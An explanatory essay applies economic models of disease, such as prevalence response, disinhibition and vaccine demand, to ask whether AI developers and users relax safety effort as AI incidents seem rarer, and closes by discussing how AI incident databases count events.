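# Does safety effort fall when AI seems safer? Testing a model from the economics of disease

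## How protection against disease rises and falls with risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become, or seems, safer. It can offset part or all of a safety gain, or outweigh it. The question is whether the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the people who use them behave this way. A developer might put less into preventing harm once incidents become rare or safeguards improve, and users might check a system's work less carefully. An incident is an observed event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. A developer's safety effort is the money, staff, computing power and testing time it spends on preventing harm, along with the features it gives up to do so.

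People take precautions when an infection is common around them and relax when it becomes rare, preventable or treatable. Economic epidemiology, a branch of economics, builds these choices into mathematical models of epidemics. McAdams (2020) traces the field's first wave to the HIV pandemic, when economists in the 1990s argued that the virus's transmission rate was not fixed because it depended on people's decisions about sex. Covid-19 set off a second wave. AI researchers have written about risk compensation, but nobody appears to have applied these models to AI developers.

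### Safer cars and riskier driving

The best-known claim of risk compensation concerns cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that such rules make accidents less harmful to drivers, who respond by driving less cautiously. According to the economist David Henderson on Econlib, Peltzman found that fewer vehicle occupants died but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

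That complete offset is in dispute. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data, concluded that the safety laws had greatly reduced deaths, and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Henderson points out that the theory never required the offset to be complete. When the price of a good falls, people buy more of it, but their total spending on it does not always rise. He also notes that faster driving saves time, so drivers receive part of the safety gain as saved time.

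Moral hazard differs from the Peltzman effect because it depends on who pays. An insured driver may grow careless because the insurer pays for crashes. Peltzman's driver speeds up because crashes have become less deadly, and could do so even while bearing their full cost. The two effects often occur together in practice. A pedestrian hit by the faster driver suffers an externality, which is harm to someone who did not decide how much risk to take.

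Crowding out occurs when someone puts less effort into protection because the hazard has fallen or because others are doing the work. For example, a parent might skip a child's vaccination because the rest of the class has been vaccinated. The parent has reduced the child's protection without taking up any new dangerous activity.

### The choice to protect or stay exposed

*Rational Epidemics and Their Public Control* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1996) develops the disease model, and *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* (Philipson, 1999) presents a compact version. In each period, an uninfected person either takes protection, such as a condom, or stays exposed. Protection brings welfare u(s,1) now and keeps the person uninfected until the next period. Exposure brings higher welfare now, u(s,0), but a chance βI of infection, where I is the prevalence, or share of the population currently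 infected, and β is the chance that contact with an infected person transmits the infection. Nobody recovers in this version, so an infected person has welfare u(i) in every later period.

Write V(s) and V(i) for the value of the rest of life to an uninfected and to an infected person, and α for the weight on the next period relative to the present one. The person stays exposed as long as

u(s,0) − u(s,1) ≥ αβI[V(s) − V(i)].

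On the left is what protection costs this period, in money, trouble or lost pleasure. On the right is the expected future loss from one period of exposure. Prevalence enters only on the right, so as the infection spreads the right side grows until it overtakes the left. The prevalence at which the two sides balance is the reservation prevalence, K. Below it protection costs more than it saves, and the person goes without. For someone who will keep up protection from that point on, the solution is

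K = (1 − α)[u(s,0) − u(s,1)] / (αβ[u(s,1) − u(i)]).

K is higher when protection is costly or unpleasant, and when people care little about the future. It is lower when infection does more damage or passes more easily between people.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of exposed life is worth 100 to someone, a year of protected life 98 and a year of infected life 48. The person values next year at 0.95 of this one, and contact with an infected partner transmits the disease one time in ten. An infected year is worth 50 less than a protected one, and losing 50 every year is equivalent to losing 50/0.05 = 1,000 today. The reservation prevalence is then 2/(0.95 × 0.1 × 1,000), or about 2.1%. When 1% of the population is infected, a year of exposure carries an expected future loss of about 0.95, less than the 2 lost by using protection, so the person stays exposed. At 3% the expected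 loss is 2.85, so the person starts to use protection, even though their character and tastes have not changed.

The rule depends on perceived risk, meaning what a decision-maker believes the risk to be. Someone who thinks prevalence is 1% when it is 3% will stay exposed and consider that sensible. Philipson conceded that empirical studies had not shown how people learn that a disease is becoming more common, and named press coverage and public surveillance as likely channels.

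### Why a growing epidemic slows itself

Each person starts taking protection abruptly, when prevalence passes their threshold. Thresholds vary because people differ in how burdensome they find protection and how much they fear infection, so protective behaviour across a population rises gradually as prevalence climbs. Philipson calls this rise the prevalence response of demand, and it reverses when prevalence falls. Its strength is measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in protective behaviour for a one percent change in prevalence.

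Standard epidemiology leaves this out. If behaviour is fixed, the hazard rate, which is the rate at which uninfected people become infected, is simply βI. Twice as many infected people means twice the danger for everyone else. In Philipson's version the hazard rate is

h(I) = βI·Q·G(I)/(1 − I),

where G(I) is the part of the population that still chooses exposure at prevalence I, and Q is the share of exposed people whom the infection has so far missed. A rise in I pushes the hazard up directly, and also by shrinking the uninfected group in the denominator. The fall in G pulls it down. Holding Q fixed, the hazard falls as prevalence rises if the elasticity of G, taken as a positive number, is at least

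1/(1 − I).

At a prevalence of 10% the elasticity must reach about 1.11, and at 50% it must reach 2. So behaviour has to respond more strongly the further the epidemic has gone. (Q in fact shrinks as the epidemic proceeds, which makes the true requirement somewhat milder.)

To illustrate the condition, suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 11% and half the population was exposed at the start. If the exposed share drops to 40%, the hazard for uninfected people falls by about 11%. If it drops only to 47.5%, the hazard rises by about 6%. People react to the danger in both cases, but only the first reaction is large enough to make the average uninfected person safer than before. Philipson saw the hazard fall as prevalence rose in HIV data from San Francisco, though he noted that hidden differences between people could also produce this pattern.

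This makes an epidemic self-limiting, but it also makes the number of cases a poor measure of the harm a disease does. Philipson compares a disease to a tax on risky behaviour. If everyone goes to great expense to avoid a tax, it raises no revenue but still does damage. When he wrote, nobody in the United States was catching polio, yet every child had to be vaccinated against it. Counting only cases would put the loss from polio at zero, because it leaves out the cost of vaccination.

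Higher risk may not lead everyone to take more precautions. Kremer, in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of the AIDS Epidemic*, found that higher HIV risk gives people with few partners a reason to have fewer, but may make people with many partners fatalistic. Someone who expects to catch the virus anyway gains little from another precaution. If cautious people withdraw and the others carry on, the pool of available partners becomes riskier, which leads more cautious people to withdraw. The same population could then settle at a low or high prevalence, and the timing of public health work could determine which.

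### Why demand for a vaccine fades before the disease does

People protect themselves less as a disease becomes rarer, so the same response that slows a growing epidemic makes it harder to end one. Philipson argues this for vaccines by contradiction. Suppose people buy vaccines at some positive price and prevalence goes to zero. At some point prevalence is so low that the vaccine is no longer worth its price to anyone, and people stop buying it. Children born after that go unvaccinated, so the number of people who can catch the disease grows. If one case in a fully susceptible population causes more than one further case, the disease spreads again, so prevalence cannot have gone to zero for good.

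The argument doesn't depend on how people form expectations or how drug companies compete. Competition lowers a vaccine's price but cannot keep it below cost. A monopolist has an extra reason not to eradicate the disease, because doing so would end demand for its vaccine. Future generations would gain most from eradication but have no way to pay today's manufacturers for it. Of the roughly forty vaccines on sale when Philipson wrote, only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its disease.

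*Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result in a different model. In its long-run equilibrium, a disease can disappear only if the vaccine is free to consumers or if nobody buys it, as with an infection too weak to sustain itself. This holds with or without subsidies and for any market structure. Both results rule out eradication through voluntary purchase at a positive price, but leave open whether free or compulsory vaccination of everyone could achieve it.

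In their model, a market can also come close to eradicating a disease. Identical, well-informed consumers decide at birth whether to buy the vaccine. Suppose each case would infect four others in a fully susceptible population, the vaccine works for 90% of those who get it, and a dose costs 10% of the harm it would on average prevent in someone certain to catch the disease. By their demand formula, about 80% of newborns get the vaccine, while eradication needs about 83%. At about 80% coverage, an unvaccinated person has a 10% lifetime risk of infection, so the next buyer would only break even.

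### Why subsidies and mandates lose force

A government subsidy does less to close the gap than the lower price alone would suggest, because as more people get the vaccine, prevalence falls and people have less reason to buy it. Philipson shows that the total effect of a price cut on long-run demand equals its direct effect multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the prevalence response grows. In the example above, halving the price to consumers raises coverage only from about 80% to 82%.

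The subsidy can still reduce disease substantially, because a small change in coverage has a large effect near the eradication threshold. In the same example, the extra coverage cuts the infection rate by slightly more than half. Philipson's result is about how much protection people buy, not how many of them fall ill, and a policy that does little to increase protection can still prevent a lot of illness.

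Partial mandates crowd out some private vaccination. Suppose a school programme covers half of all children, and 40% of the rest get the vaccine privately, for a total of 70%. If private demand stayed at 40%, extending the programme to 60% of children would raise the total to only 76%, because some of the newly covered children would have had the vaccine anyway. If the fall in cases then lowers private demand to 30%, the total is 72%, so the ten-point extension raises vaccination by only two points.

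The timing of a subsidy also matters. A subsidy for protection changes the behaviour only of people whose reservation prevalence is above the current level, since everyone else is already protecting themselves. A programme that starts late in an epidemic therefore pays many people for protection they were already using. Philipson concludes that a subsidy can have less effect when the disease is more common.

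### Fewer cases, fewer infections per exposure, milder infections

Risk can fall because cases become rarer, because each exposure is less likely to infect, or because infection does less damage. Vaccines and preventive drugs lower the chance of infection per exposure, and treatment reduces the harm infection does. Disinhibition is the drop in protective behaviour that follows from any of these. Philipson expected the HIV drugs of the late 1990s to have this effect, with less safe sex offsetting part of the medical gain.

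The person with a reservation prevalence of 2.1% uses protection because prevalence is 3%. Each of the changes below halves the expected loss from a year of exposure, from 2.85 to about 1.43. Protection still costs 2, so the person stops using it.

| What changes | Reservation prevalence afterwards | Yearly chance of infection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence halves to 1.5% | 2.1% | 0.15% |
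| A preventive drug halves the chance of transmission | 4.2% | 0.15% |
| A treatment halves the yearly harm of infection | 4.2% | 0.30% |

Protection in this model is perfect, so the person's chance of infection rises from zero after each of these improvements. The person is still better off, with an expected loss of 1.43 instead of a certain cost of 2. Someone who never used protection simply gains, since the drug halves their chance of infection and the treatment makes infection milder. If a programme were judged by the number of infections, the treatment would appear to have the worst result, even though it halves the harm of each infection.

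The changes also differ in how long they last. When only prevalence has fallen, the person's threshold does not change, and they take precautions again if a new outbreak pushes prevalence back up to it. A drug or a treatment raises the threshold, so prevalence must reach 4.2% before the person takes precautions again.

As a disease becomes rarer, demand for treatment can rise even as demand for protection falls. Rowthorn and Toxvaerd (2020), in *The Optimal Control of Infectious Diseases*, study an infection that people can catch repeatedly. The benefit of preventing it rises with prevalence, but the benefit of treating it falls, because people who are treated stay healthy only briefly when the infection is widespread.

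### When a preventive drug raises prevalence

The single-person example took prevalence as fixed. If many people drop protection at once, prevalence will change, and the final result could be worse than the starting point. *Recurrent Infection and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2010) proves that under certain assumptions the result is always worse, at least in the long run. The published version, *Rational Disinhibition and Externalities in Prevention* (Toxvaerd, 2019), applies the analysis to pre-exposure prophylaxis, a drug that uninfected people take to lower their chance of catching HIV.

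The assumptions are strong. Everyone is identical, mixes at random, knows the current prevalence and correctly foresees its course. Infection shows at once. People recover at rate γ and can then catch the disease again. They choose their protection from moment to moment, at a cost c per unit of time for full protection, and being healthy is worth π more than being infected. With β for infectivity and ρ for the rate at which people discount the future, prevalence in the long run settles at

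I* = c(ρ + γ)/(β(π − c)).

Infectivity, β, is in the denominator of I*, so a drug that lowers β raises I*. Everyone uses protection when prevalence is above I*, which makes prevalence fall, and nobody does when it is below I*, which makes it rise. Prevalence can stay constant only where people are indifferent between protection and exposure. That happens at one particular value of βI, the infection rate that an exposed person faces, so if β halves, I has to double to restore that rate.

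With invented values of c = 1, π = 10, γ = 0.5, ρ = 0.05 and β = 2, long-run prevalence in the economic model is about 3.1%. A drug that halves β raises prevalence to 6.1%, and the average exposure of uninfected people rises from 26% to 53% of the maximum. In the standard model, which has no protective behaviour, the same drug cuts prevalence from 75% to 50%.

The result holds only while people still use some protection, which requires c < π(β − γ)/(β + ρ). In the example, prevalence rises as the drug improves, until it peaks at about 11% when the drug has cut infectivity by 72%. Beyond that point nobody uses protection, so each further improvement lowers prevalence, and the disease dies out once the cut exceeds 75%.

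The model's other limit is that it assumes everyone is identical, so the whole population is indifferent between protection and exposure at the same time. If people's thresholds differ, only those near their threshold change their behaviour. A rough calculation from the same balance of infections and recoveries, which is not in Toxvaerd's paper, suggests that prevalence rises only if exposure grows by more than about 1% for each 1% fall in the infection rate that exposed people face. If exposure grows by less, the drug lowers prevalence, though by less than it would if behaviour stayed fixed, so predicting its effect requires measuring how strongly people respond.

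Higher prevalence also does not necessarily mean lower welfare. In the example, when prevalence doubles, the combined yearly cost of illness and protection rises only from 1.025 to 1.05 per person, because people save nearly as much on protection as they lose in health. They also enjoy a period of freer behaviour while prevalence climbs to its new level. Toxvaerd finds that the drug's overall effect on welfare is ambiguous when individuals decide for themselves. A planner who controlled everyone's behaviour could always use the drug to improve welfare.

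Individuals do worse than the planner because of an externality. A person who avoids infection also protects others who are uninfected now or will be later, but does not take that benefit into account. The gap disappears if people never recover from the disease. Identical people then all start to protect themselves at the same prevalence, so nobody is left exposed who could benefit from others starting earlier.

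Goodkin-Gold and colleagues reach a matching result for vaccines sold under perfect competition. They find that as long as some but not all people buy the vaccine, a more infectious disease infects fewer people, because more people get vaccinated, and welfare stays the same. If the disease became less infectious within that range, people would take the entire gain as savings on vaccines and none of it as better health.

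### Possible counterparts in AI

To apply the model to AI, let θ be the baseline hazard, the chance of harm from a system before the developer's own safety effort, and let e be that effort. The residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after the effort. A developer who sees the hazard fall could reduce e, which is called crowding out. It could also make a deployment response by releasing more capable systems, or releasing systems more widely, because they have become or seem safer.

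The match below is a hypothesis that the epidemiology does not establish. A case of measles causes further cases, but an AI incident does not generally cause another, so the disease model's results that depend on contagion may not apply to AI. The choice between paying for protection and accepting a risk does not depend on contagion. If that part of the model applies to AI, safety effort should fall in quiet periods and recover after incidents. It should fall further where safety work is expensive relative to the harm the decision-maker expects to bear.

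| Part of the disease model | Proposed AI counterpart | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cases | Fewer observed incidents | Lower perceived risk, then less care, which returns after a new incident |
| Lower chance of infection per exposure (vaccine, preventive drug) | Safeguards that prevent harm, such as filters that block dangerous outputs | Less safety effort elsewhere, or wider release |
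| Lower cost of infection (treatment) | Measures that limit damage, such as backups and fast shutdown | More tolerance of incidents, each of them less harmful |
| A person deciding whether to use protection | A developer choosing its safety effort and what to release | An incident rate below which the developer stops paying for extra safety work |
| A person deciding whether to use protection | A user choosing how closely to check an AI system's work | Less checking as errors become rare |

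## What studies of disease behaviour have found

Economists have tested the prevalence response mainly on HIV, because surveys record several ways people lower their risk, such as using condoms or having fewer partners. They have also studied demand for vaccines during outbreaks. In most of these studies, people protected themselves more when a disease spread, though often only slightly. The findings on disinhibition are more mixed, and researchers found that people were no less careful after some vaccines and operations.

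### Condom use as AIDS spread

Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson (1996), in *The responsiveness of the demand for condoms*, compared young adults' condom use with the prevalence of AIDS in their states. They used 11,351 person-years of data from a long-running US survey, covering respondents aged 25 to 27 from 1984 to 1990. In 1984 condom use hardly differed between states. According to Philipson, 8.5% of respondents in the states with the least AIDS had used condoms in the past month, compared with 9.8% in the states with the most. By 1990 the shares were 12.0% and 19.4%. The researchers attributed more than half of the rise in condom use among young adults in the late 1980s to the spread of AIDS.

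Married people served as a comparison group, since a local epidemic should matter little to a faithful couple. Philipson reports that their condom use did not respond to AIDS prevalence, but for married men the response is insignificant only in the estimates that adjust for personal and regional characteristics. In the raw figures for 1990, 8.2% of married men used condoms in the lowest-prevalence states and 20.8% in the highest, a statistically significant difference. Something other than fear of AIDS may therefore have raised condom use in the high-prevalence states, including among single people.

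The abstract reports that a 1% increase in AIDS prevalence raised condom use by up to 50% in the most responsive groups. That cannot be literally true, because in a group where one person in five used condoms, everyone would be using them after prevalence had risen by about 4%. The elasticities that Philipson reprints are at most about 0.5, so the abstract most likely means half of one percent. For all men and women in 1990, the elasticity was 0.085, which means that doubling AIDS prevalence would raise condom use by about 6%, for example from 16% of people to 17%. Guillon and Thuilliez (2015) make the same mistake in their review of the field, *HIV and Rational risky behaviors*, where they read 0.0848 as an 8.48% increase.

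With the unit corrected, the response looks too weak to have turned the epidemic around. In Philipson's model, the danger to uninfected people falls only if a 1% rise in prevalence cuts exposure by more than 1%. About 16% of the respondents used condoms in 1990, so an elasticity of 0.085 for condom use works out at a cut in exposure of less than 0.02%. Even in a group with an elasticity of 0.5 where a third of people used condoms, exposure would fall by only 0.25%. (This is a rough calculation from the published figures, and it ignores other precautions.)

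In an earlier version of the study, *Will the AIDS Epidemic be Self-Limiting?* (1994), Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson found that some new condom users had given up other contraception. Condoms replaced every other method, including some that prevent pregnancy better, so the added protection against AIDS came partly at the expense of protection against pregnancy.

### Gay men in San Francisco

Philipson's other main evidence comes from a study of unmarried men in San Francisco, whom researchers interviewed every six months between 1983 and 1992. About 40% of the sample had HIV, and that share rose slowly. Meanwhile, the rate at which uninfected men caught the virus fell, then levelled off around the tenth round of interviews.

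At a prevalence of 40%, exposure has to fall by about 1.7% for each 1% rise in prevalence to produce such a decline. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, estimated from the same men's answers that a 10% rise in prevalence reduced risky behaviour by about 5%. That is less than a third of the response the model requires. Auld's method probably understates the response, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that something else also contributed to the decline. The hidden differences that Philipson mentions could be part of the explanation. If the men who took the most risks caught HIV first, those still uninfected would have been the more cautious ones all along, and infection rates would have fallen without anyone changing their behaviour.

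The average also hides large differences between people. Guillon and Thuilliez report that, in Auld's results, a 10% rise in prevalence made the least sexually active men change partners 8.2% less often, but the most active only 1.1% less often. The men who matter most to the spread of the disease therefore responded least, which fits Kremer's argument that people with many partners may become fatalistic.

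Counting partners or condoms can miss part of the response, because people also choose whom to sleep with. Philipson and William Dow found that people with HIV in San Francisco were more than twice as likely as others to have a partner with HIV. They estimated that this sorting reduced new infections by about a third compared with random matching.

### When risky behaviour causes the prevalence

Comparisons between places suffer from reverse causation, because behaviour affects prevalence as well as responding to it. Suppose that before HIV arrives, 40% of adults in one town and 20% in another have several partners. The virus spreads further in the first town, and a quarter of those with several partners there stop, which leaves 30%. A researcher who compares the towns afterwards finds more HIV and more risk-taking in the first, and may conclude that nobody responded to the danger.

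This bias makes a response harder to detect, so a study that still finds one has probably underestimated it. Other errors can make the response look larger than it is. If governments run prevention campaigns where HIV is common, a researcher may attribute to prevalence a change that the campaigns caused.

Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, asked why people in sub-Saharan Africa appeared to have changed their sexual behaviour so little in response to HIV. In survey data from 14 countries, risky sex was if anything more common where HIV was more common. But risky sex also spreads HIV, so to isolate the effect of prevalence on behaviour, she used only the differences in prevalence predicted by each place's distance from the virus's origin in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The virus took time to travel, so more distant places should have less of it for reasons unrelated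 to how people there behave.

The result changed sign, with a doubling of HIV prevalence reducing married people's chance of having several partners by 20% and their chance of doing so without using condoms by 30%. Unmarried people showed no significant change. Distance from the virus's origin is an imperfect guide to prevalence. Lesotho is more than twice as far from the origin as Zambia but had a higher prevalence (24% against 14%). The method also fails if distance affects sexual behaviour other than through prevalence. Oster checked that distance was unrelated to premarital sex before HIV appeared, and to education and income before the epidemic.

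Oster also found a reason for the weak response. HIV kills roughly ten years after infection, so a man who expects to live another eleven years loses one year by catching it, while a man who expects another fifty loses forty. People responded less where other causes of death were common. Risky behaviour fell considerably as HIV spread in areas without malaria, but did not fall at all in areas with a lot of it. In the disease model, people with less to lose have a higher reservation prevalence. Oster found no sign that people responded more where they knew more about HIV, though her measure of knowledge was crude.

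Few other studies deal with reverse causation so directly. Guillon and Thuilliez screened 12,545 articles published between 1990 and 2013 and kept 167 quantitative studies of HIV risk and behaviour, of which 93 contained at least one significant correlation in the expected direction. This is a lenient test because a study of many behaviours has many chances to pass. Most of the studies used people's own estimates of their risk, and only ten used an objective measure such as prevalence. Seven of the ten supported the idea that behaviour responds to prevalence, but only Oster's both measured that response directly and dealt properly with reverse causation.

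The three unsupportive studies are not strong evidence against a response either. Two looked at births or contraception across African populations, but an epidemic that kills adults and children can also change how many children people want, which could mask a change in protection. The third found that married people in Malawi used condoms no more or less after their spouse took an HIV test, but it could not establish which change came first.

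### Vaccination during outbreaks

Vaccine records avoid some of these problems because they give a date for each decision. Philipson studied the US measles outbreak of 1989 to 1991 and found that children got their first measles vaccine sooner when their state had more cases. The number of cases had a larger effect than any other factor he examined, including several public health policies.

For influenza, Philipson cites the economist John Mullahy's work on a 1991 US survey. Fewer than 5% of people under 50 had the vaccine, compared with about half of those over 70, who are much more likely to die of flu. Demand was also higher in areas with recent outbreaks. The age pattern is evidence that people respond to how dangerous an infection would be for them, but weaker evidence that they respond to prevalence. Older people also see doctors more often, which may explain part of the difference.

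American children normally get their first dose of measles vaccine at 12 months or later. During the 2025 outbreak in Texas, shots at 6 to 11 months rose from less than 1% to 20% of first doses, according to the health data company Truveta, which analysed the records of nearly 83,000 Texas children under two. Nina Masters, one of the researchers, told the Texas Tribune (2025) that parents "really are scared" and did not want to wait. But the rise followed federal guidance in March 2025 that recommended early vaccination in the affected areas, so the effects of fear and official advice are hard to separate. AJMC (2025), a medical news outlet, adds that the study did not account for factors affecting uptake and covered only children who saw doctors regularly.

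Most parents who rush to vaccinate a baby at six months would otherwise have done so at twelve. The outbreak was worst among people less willing to vaccinate at all. Texas counted 762 confirmed cases and two deaths before it ended in August. In Gaines County, at the centre of the outbreak, overall vaccination coverage was 82%, but CIDRAP's *State, county MMR vaccination data mask wide disparities in school uptake* reports rates as low as 46% in some schools. *Notes from the Field*, by health officials who worked in the affected community, describes low vaccination and widespread distrust of outside institutions there. As with Auld's San Francisco men, the people at greatest risk seem to have responded least.

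In a second study, of more than 320,000 US children, Truveta found that the share who got their first measles dose on time had fallen before the outbreak, from 79.9% in 2021 to 76.9% in 2024. The disease model predicts such a decline when a disease is rare, but the pandemic disrupted routine care and may also have reduced trust in vaccines, so these figures cannot confirm the model.

### Better HIV treatment and lower perceived risk

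Effective combination drugs for HIV arrived in 1996 and made infection far less deadly. The economists Pierre-Yves Geoffard and Stéphane Méchoulan compared surveys of gay men in San Francisco from before and after the drugs arrived. Geoffard and Méchoulan estimated, according to Guillon and Thuilliez, that the drugs raised the probability of unprotected anal sex by about 8% among men who had already taken an HIV test. In surveys of men in Scottish gay bars between 1996 and 2002, those who said the new treatments had made them worry less about HIV had 38% higher odds of unprotected sex with casual partners. The Scottish result is only a correlation, so men who already took risks may have adopted the reassuring belief afterwards.

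Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman (2006), in *HIV Breakthroughs and Risky Sexual Behavior*, found a larger effect among people who already had HIV. US states differ in who qualifies for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so patients' access to treatment varied for reasons other than their behaviour. Treatment more than doubled their number of sexual partners. The economists calculated that a change of this size would raise uninfected people's risk of infection by at least 44%.

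The patients Lakdawalla and colleagues studied were already infected, and they had more partners largely because they were healthier and lived longer, so this is not quite disinhibition. Most of the added risk fell on other people, which makes it an externality. In the HPTN 052 trial, reported in 2011, treatment reduced new infections by 96%. If a patient had twice as many partners but was 96% less likely to infect each of them, the number of people they infected in a year would still fall by about 92%. Lakdawalla and colleagues' patients had older drugs, so the two results do not combine exactly, but they illustrate how much behaviour would have to change to cancel a large medical gain.

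People may also take fewer precautions when they learn that a risk is smaller than they had thought. In a San Francisco study from 1988 and 1989, high-risk participants who learned from an HIV test that they were uninfected increased their sexual contacts by 16%, according to Philipson. In Malawi, people tended to overestimate how common HIV was, and a testing campaign gave them reason to lower their estimates. Two years later, condom use was lower in villages where more people had learned their results. Guillon and Thuilliez put the drop at 38 percentage points when 10% more villagers learned their results, but the coefficient they print implies a drop of about 4 percentage points.

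### After an operation, a vaccine or a mask

Male circumcision lowers a man's chance of catching HIV from a woman. Nicholas Wilson, Wentao Xiong and Christine Mattson studied men in a randomised trial in Kenya. Chance decided who was offered the operation, so cautious and reckless men should have been equally common in both groups. Guillon and Thuilliez report in their review that the trial found no evidence of risk compensation, even though circumcised men knew they had had the operation and so could have reacted to it. The review also describes a study of people who joined an HIV vaccine trial in South Africa, which found no increase in risk-taking either.

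Some people worried that girls vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, would have riskier sex. Goldszmidt, Petherick and colleagues (2021), in *Protective Behaviors Against COVID-19 by Individual Vaccination Status in 12 Countries*, describe that worry as unfounded. Researchers can check for such a change by looking at infections with strains of the virus that the vaccine doesn't cover, rather than relying on what people say about their sex lives. If vaccinated people took more risks, they should catch more of those strains. *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (2026) develops this approach.

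The evidence on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) for HIV is less reassuring. Goldszmidt and colleagues note signs of riskier behaviour among people who take it. Using fewer condoms would not necessarily lead to more HIV, since the drug replaces the protection they gave. But the drug does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, and *Stability and bifurcations of a minimal model* (2025) examines how this risk compensation could affect their spread. *Give PrEP a chance* questions whether risk compensation is a useful concept here, partly because the concept grew out of Peltzman's disputed findings on cars.

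Ordinary vaccine trials cannot show whether people take more risks once vaccinated, because participants in a blinded trial do not know whether they received the vaccine. *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour* (2026) acknowledges that risk compensation "might not be pervasive" but argues that studies of vaccines in everyday use should separate the effect of the vaccine from the effect of changed behaviour. As an invented example, if a vaccine cuts the chance of infection per contact by 60% and people then have 25% more contacts, their overall risk falls by 50% instead of 60%. They would need two and a half times as many contacts as before to cancel the benefit entirely.

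The largest study of behaviour after Covid-19 vaccination found no sign that people took more risks because of their own dose. Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, followed 161,309 adults under 65 between October 2020 and September 2021. They included only people who got vaccinated at some point, because those who refuse differ in many other ways. They tracked ten behaviours, including physical contact with people outside the household, home visits and commuting. Social contact was increasing throughout the period, but a person's first dose made little difference to the trend. For example, the chance of physical contact with someone under 18 was rising by 4.8 percentage points per hundred days before the dose and 4.7 points just after it.

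In a sample of about 500,000 people, however, the same researchers found that contacts increased as vaccination spread through the wider population, even after they adjusted for changes in government policy. This is hard to explain with the simple model, in which a person's own protection should matter most. One possible explanation is that people judge danger by what is happening around them. Another is that people need others to socialise with, so one person's vaccination has little effect on their contacts until their friends are also willing to meet. The population result is less certain than the individual one, because vaccination rose while the seasons were changing and restrictions were easing.

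Experiments with face masks suggest that people offset part of the added safety by taking more risk. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, people stood nearer to someone wearing a mask, but the researchers concluded that this compensation was "at best partial". They distinguish it from risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and take more risk whenever they feel safer than that.

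### Conditions that favour compensation

James Hedlund reviewed the evidence on injuries in *Risky business* (2000), a lecture covering measures such as airbags, seat belt laws and childproof medicine bottles. He concluded that risk compensation occurs in some settings and not in others. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which tests language models for human biases, summarises the four factors he identified:

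- **Visibility:** people know that the safety measure is there.
- **Perceived effect:** they notice that it makes them safer or changes what they are doing.
- **Motive:** they would gain something by behaving differently.
- **Control:** they are free to change their behaviour.

Better HIV treatment met all four conditions. It was widely publicised, it made infection much less frightening, many people disliked condoms, and couples could decide for themselves whether to use them. HPV vaccination has a smaller perceived effect because it mostly prevents cancers that would appear years later, and it doesn't remove other reasons for caution, such as pregnancy. During the pandemic, legal restrictions limited what newly vaccinated people could do, which may help explain why Buckell and colleagues found so little change in behaviour after a person's own dose.

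The circumcision result fits this pattern less well. The men in Kenya knew they had been circumcised and were free to use condoms less, and those who disliked condoms had a motive to do so. Unless they doubted that circumcision protected them, all four conditions held, yet the trial found no compensation. Hedlund's conditions may be more useful for identifying where compensation is unlikely than for predicting where it will happen.

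## What AI incidents reveal about risk, and what they miss

In the disease studies, people reacted to what they could learn about an infection from case counts, press coverage or sick friends. AI developers and users also need a way to judge the size of a risk, and the nearest counterpart to prevalence is the rate of observed incidents. Public records show that rate only roughly, cover too few years to reveal much about rare events, and become partly outdated whenever a new model replaces an old one.

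### What the databases count

The best-known record of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) describes in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. It includes both near misses and actual harm. RockCyber, a security consultancy, cites annual totals from Stanford University's yearly AI Index: 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. No comparable total exists for 2026 yet, but the database's numbering has reached at least 1,697. Totals for past years change as editors add older cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

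*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, 37% more than the 108 in Atherton's earlier roundup for the three months to January. This increase does not show that harm rose by 37%, because only about a third of the first 122 incidents in the newer batch happened between May and July, according to the dates in the database. One of the others is an alleged wrongful arrest from 2021.

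The batch also reflects where the editors looked. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, then searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 13 of the 148 titles mention Kosovo. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or at a company.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects events from news articles. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could lead to harm. That is more than ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database, so the counting method affects the total far more than a year's growth in either source. The OECD says incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI is causing less trouble, or because journalists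 are writing more about AI companies' products and share prices.

If the editors of an incident database rely on news coverage, their count can also fall while the harm continues, because the press may stop reporting incidents that have become familiar. The first lawyer to cite a court case invented by a chatbot made headlines, but the hundredth may not.

Company disclosures can push the incident count the other way. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models and revealed six more incidents, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A company that searches harder for failures and publishes them will look more dangerous than one that does neither.

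### From a count to a rate

Prevalence is measured relative to the size of the population, but an incident count isn't adjusted for how much AI is used. Incidents rose 55%, from 233 to 362, but if AI use doubled over the same year, incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use grew by only 30%, incidents per use rose by about 20%.

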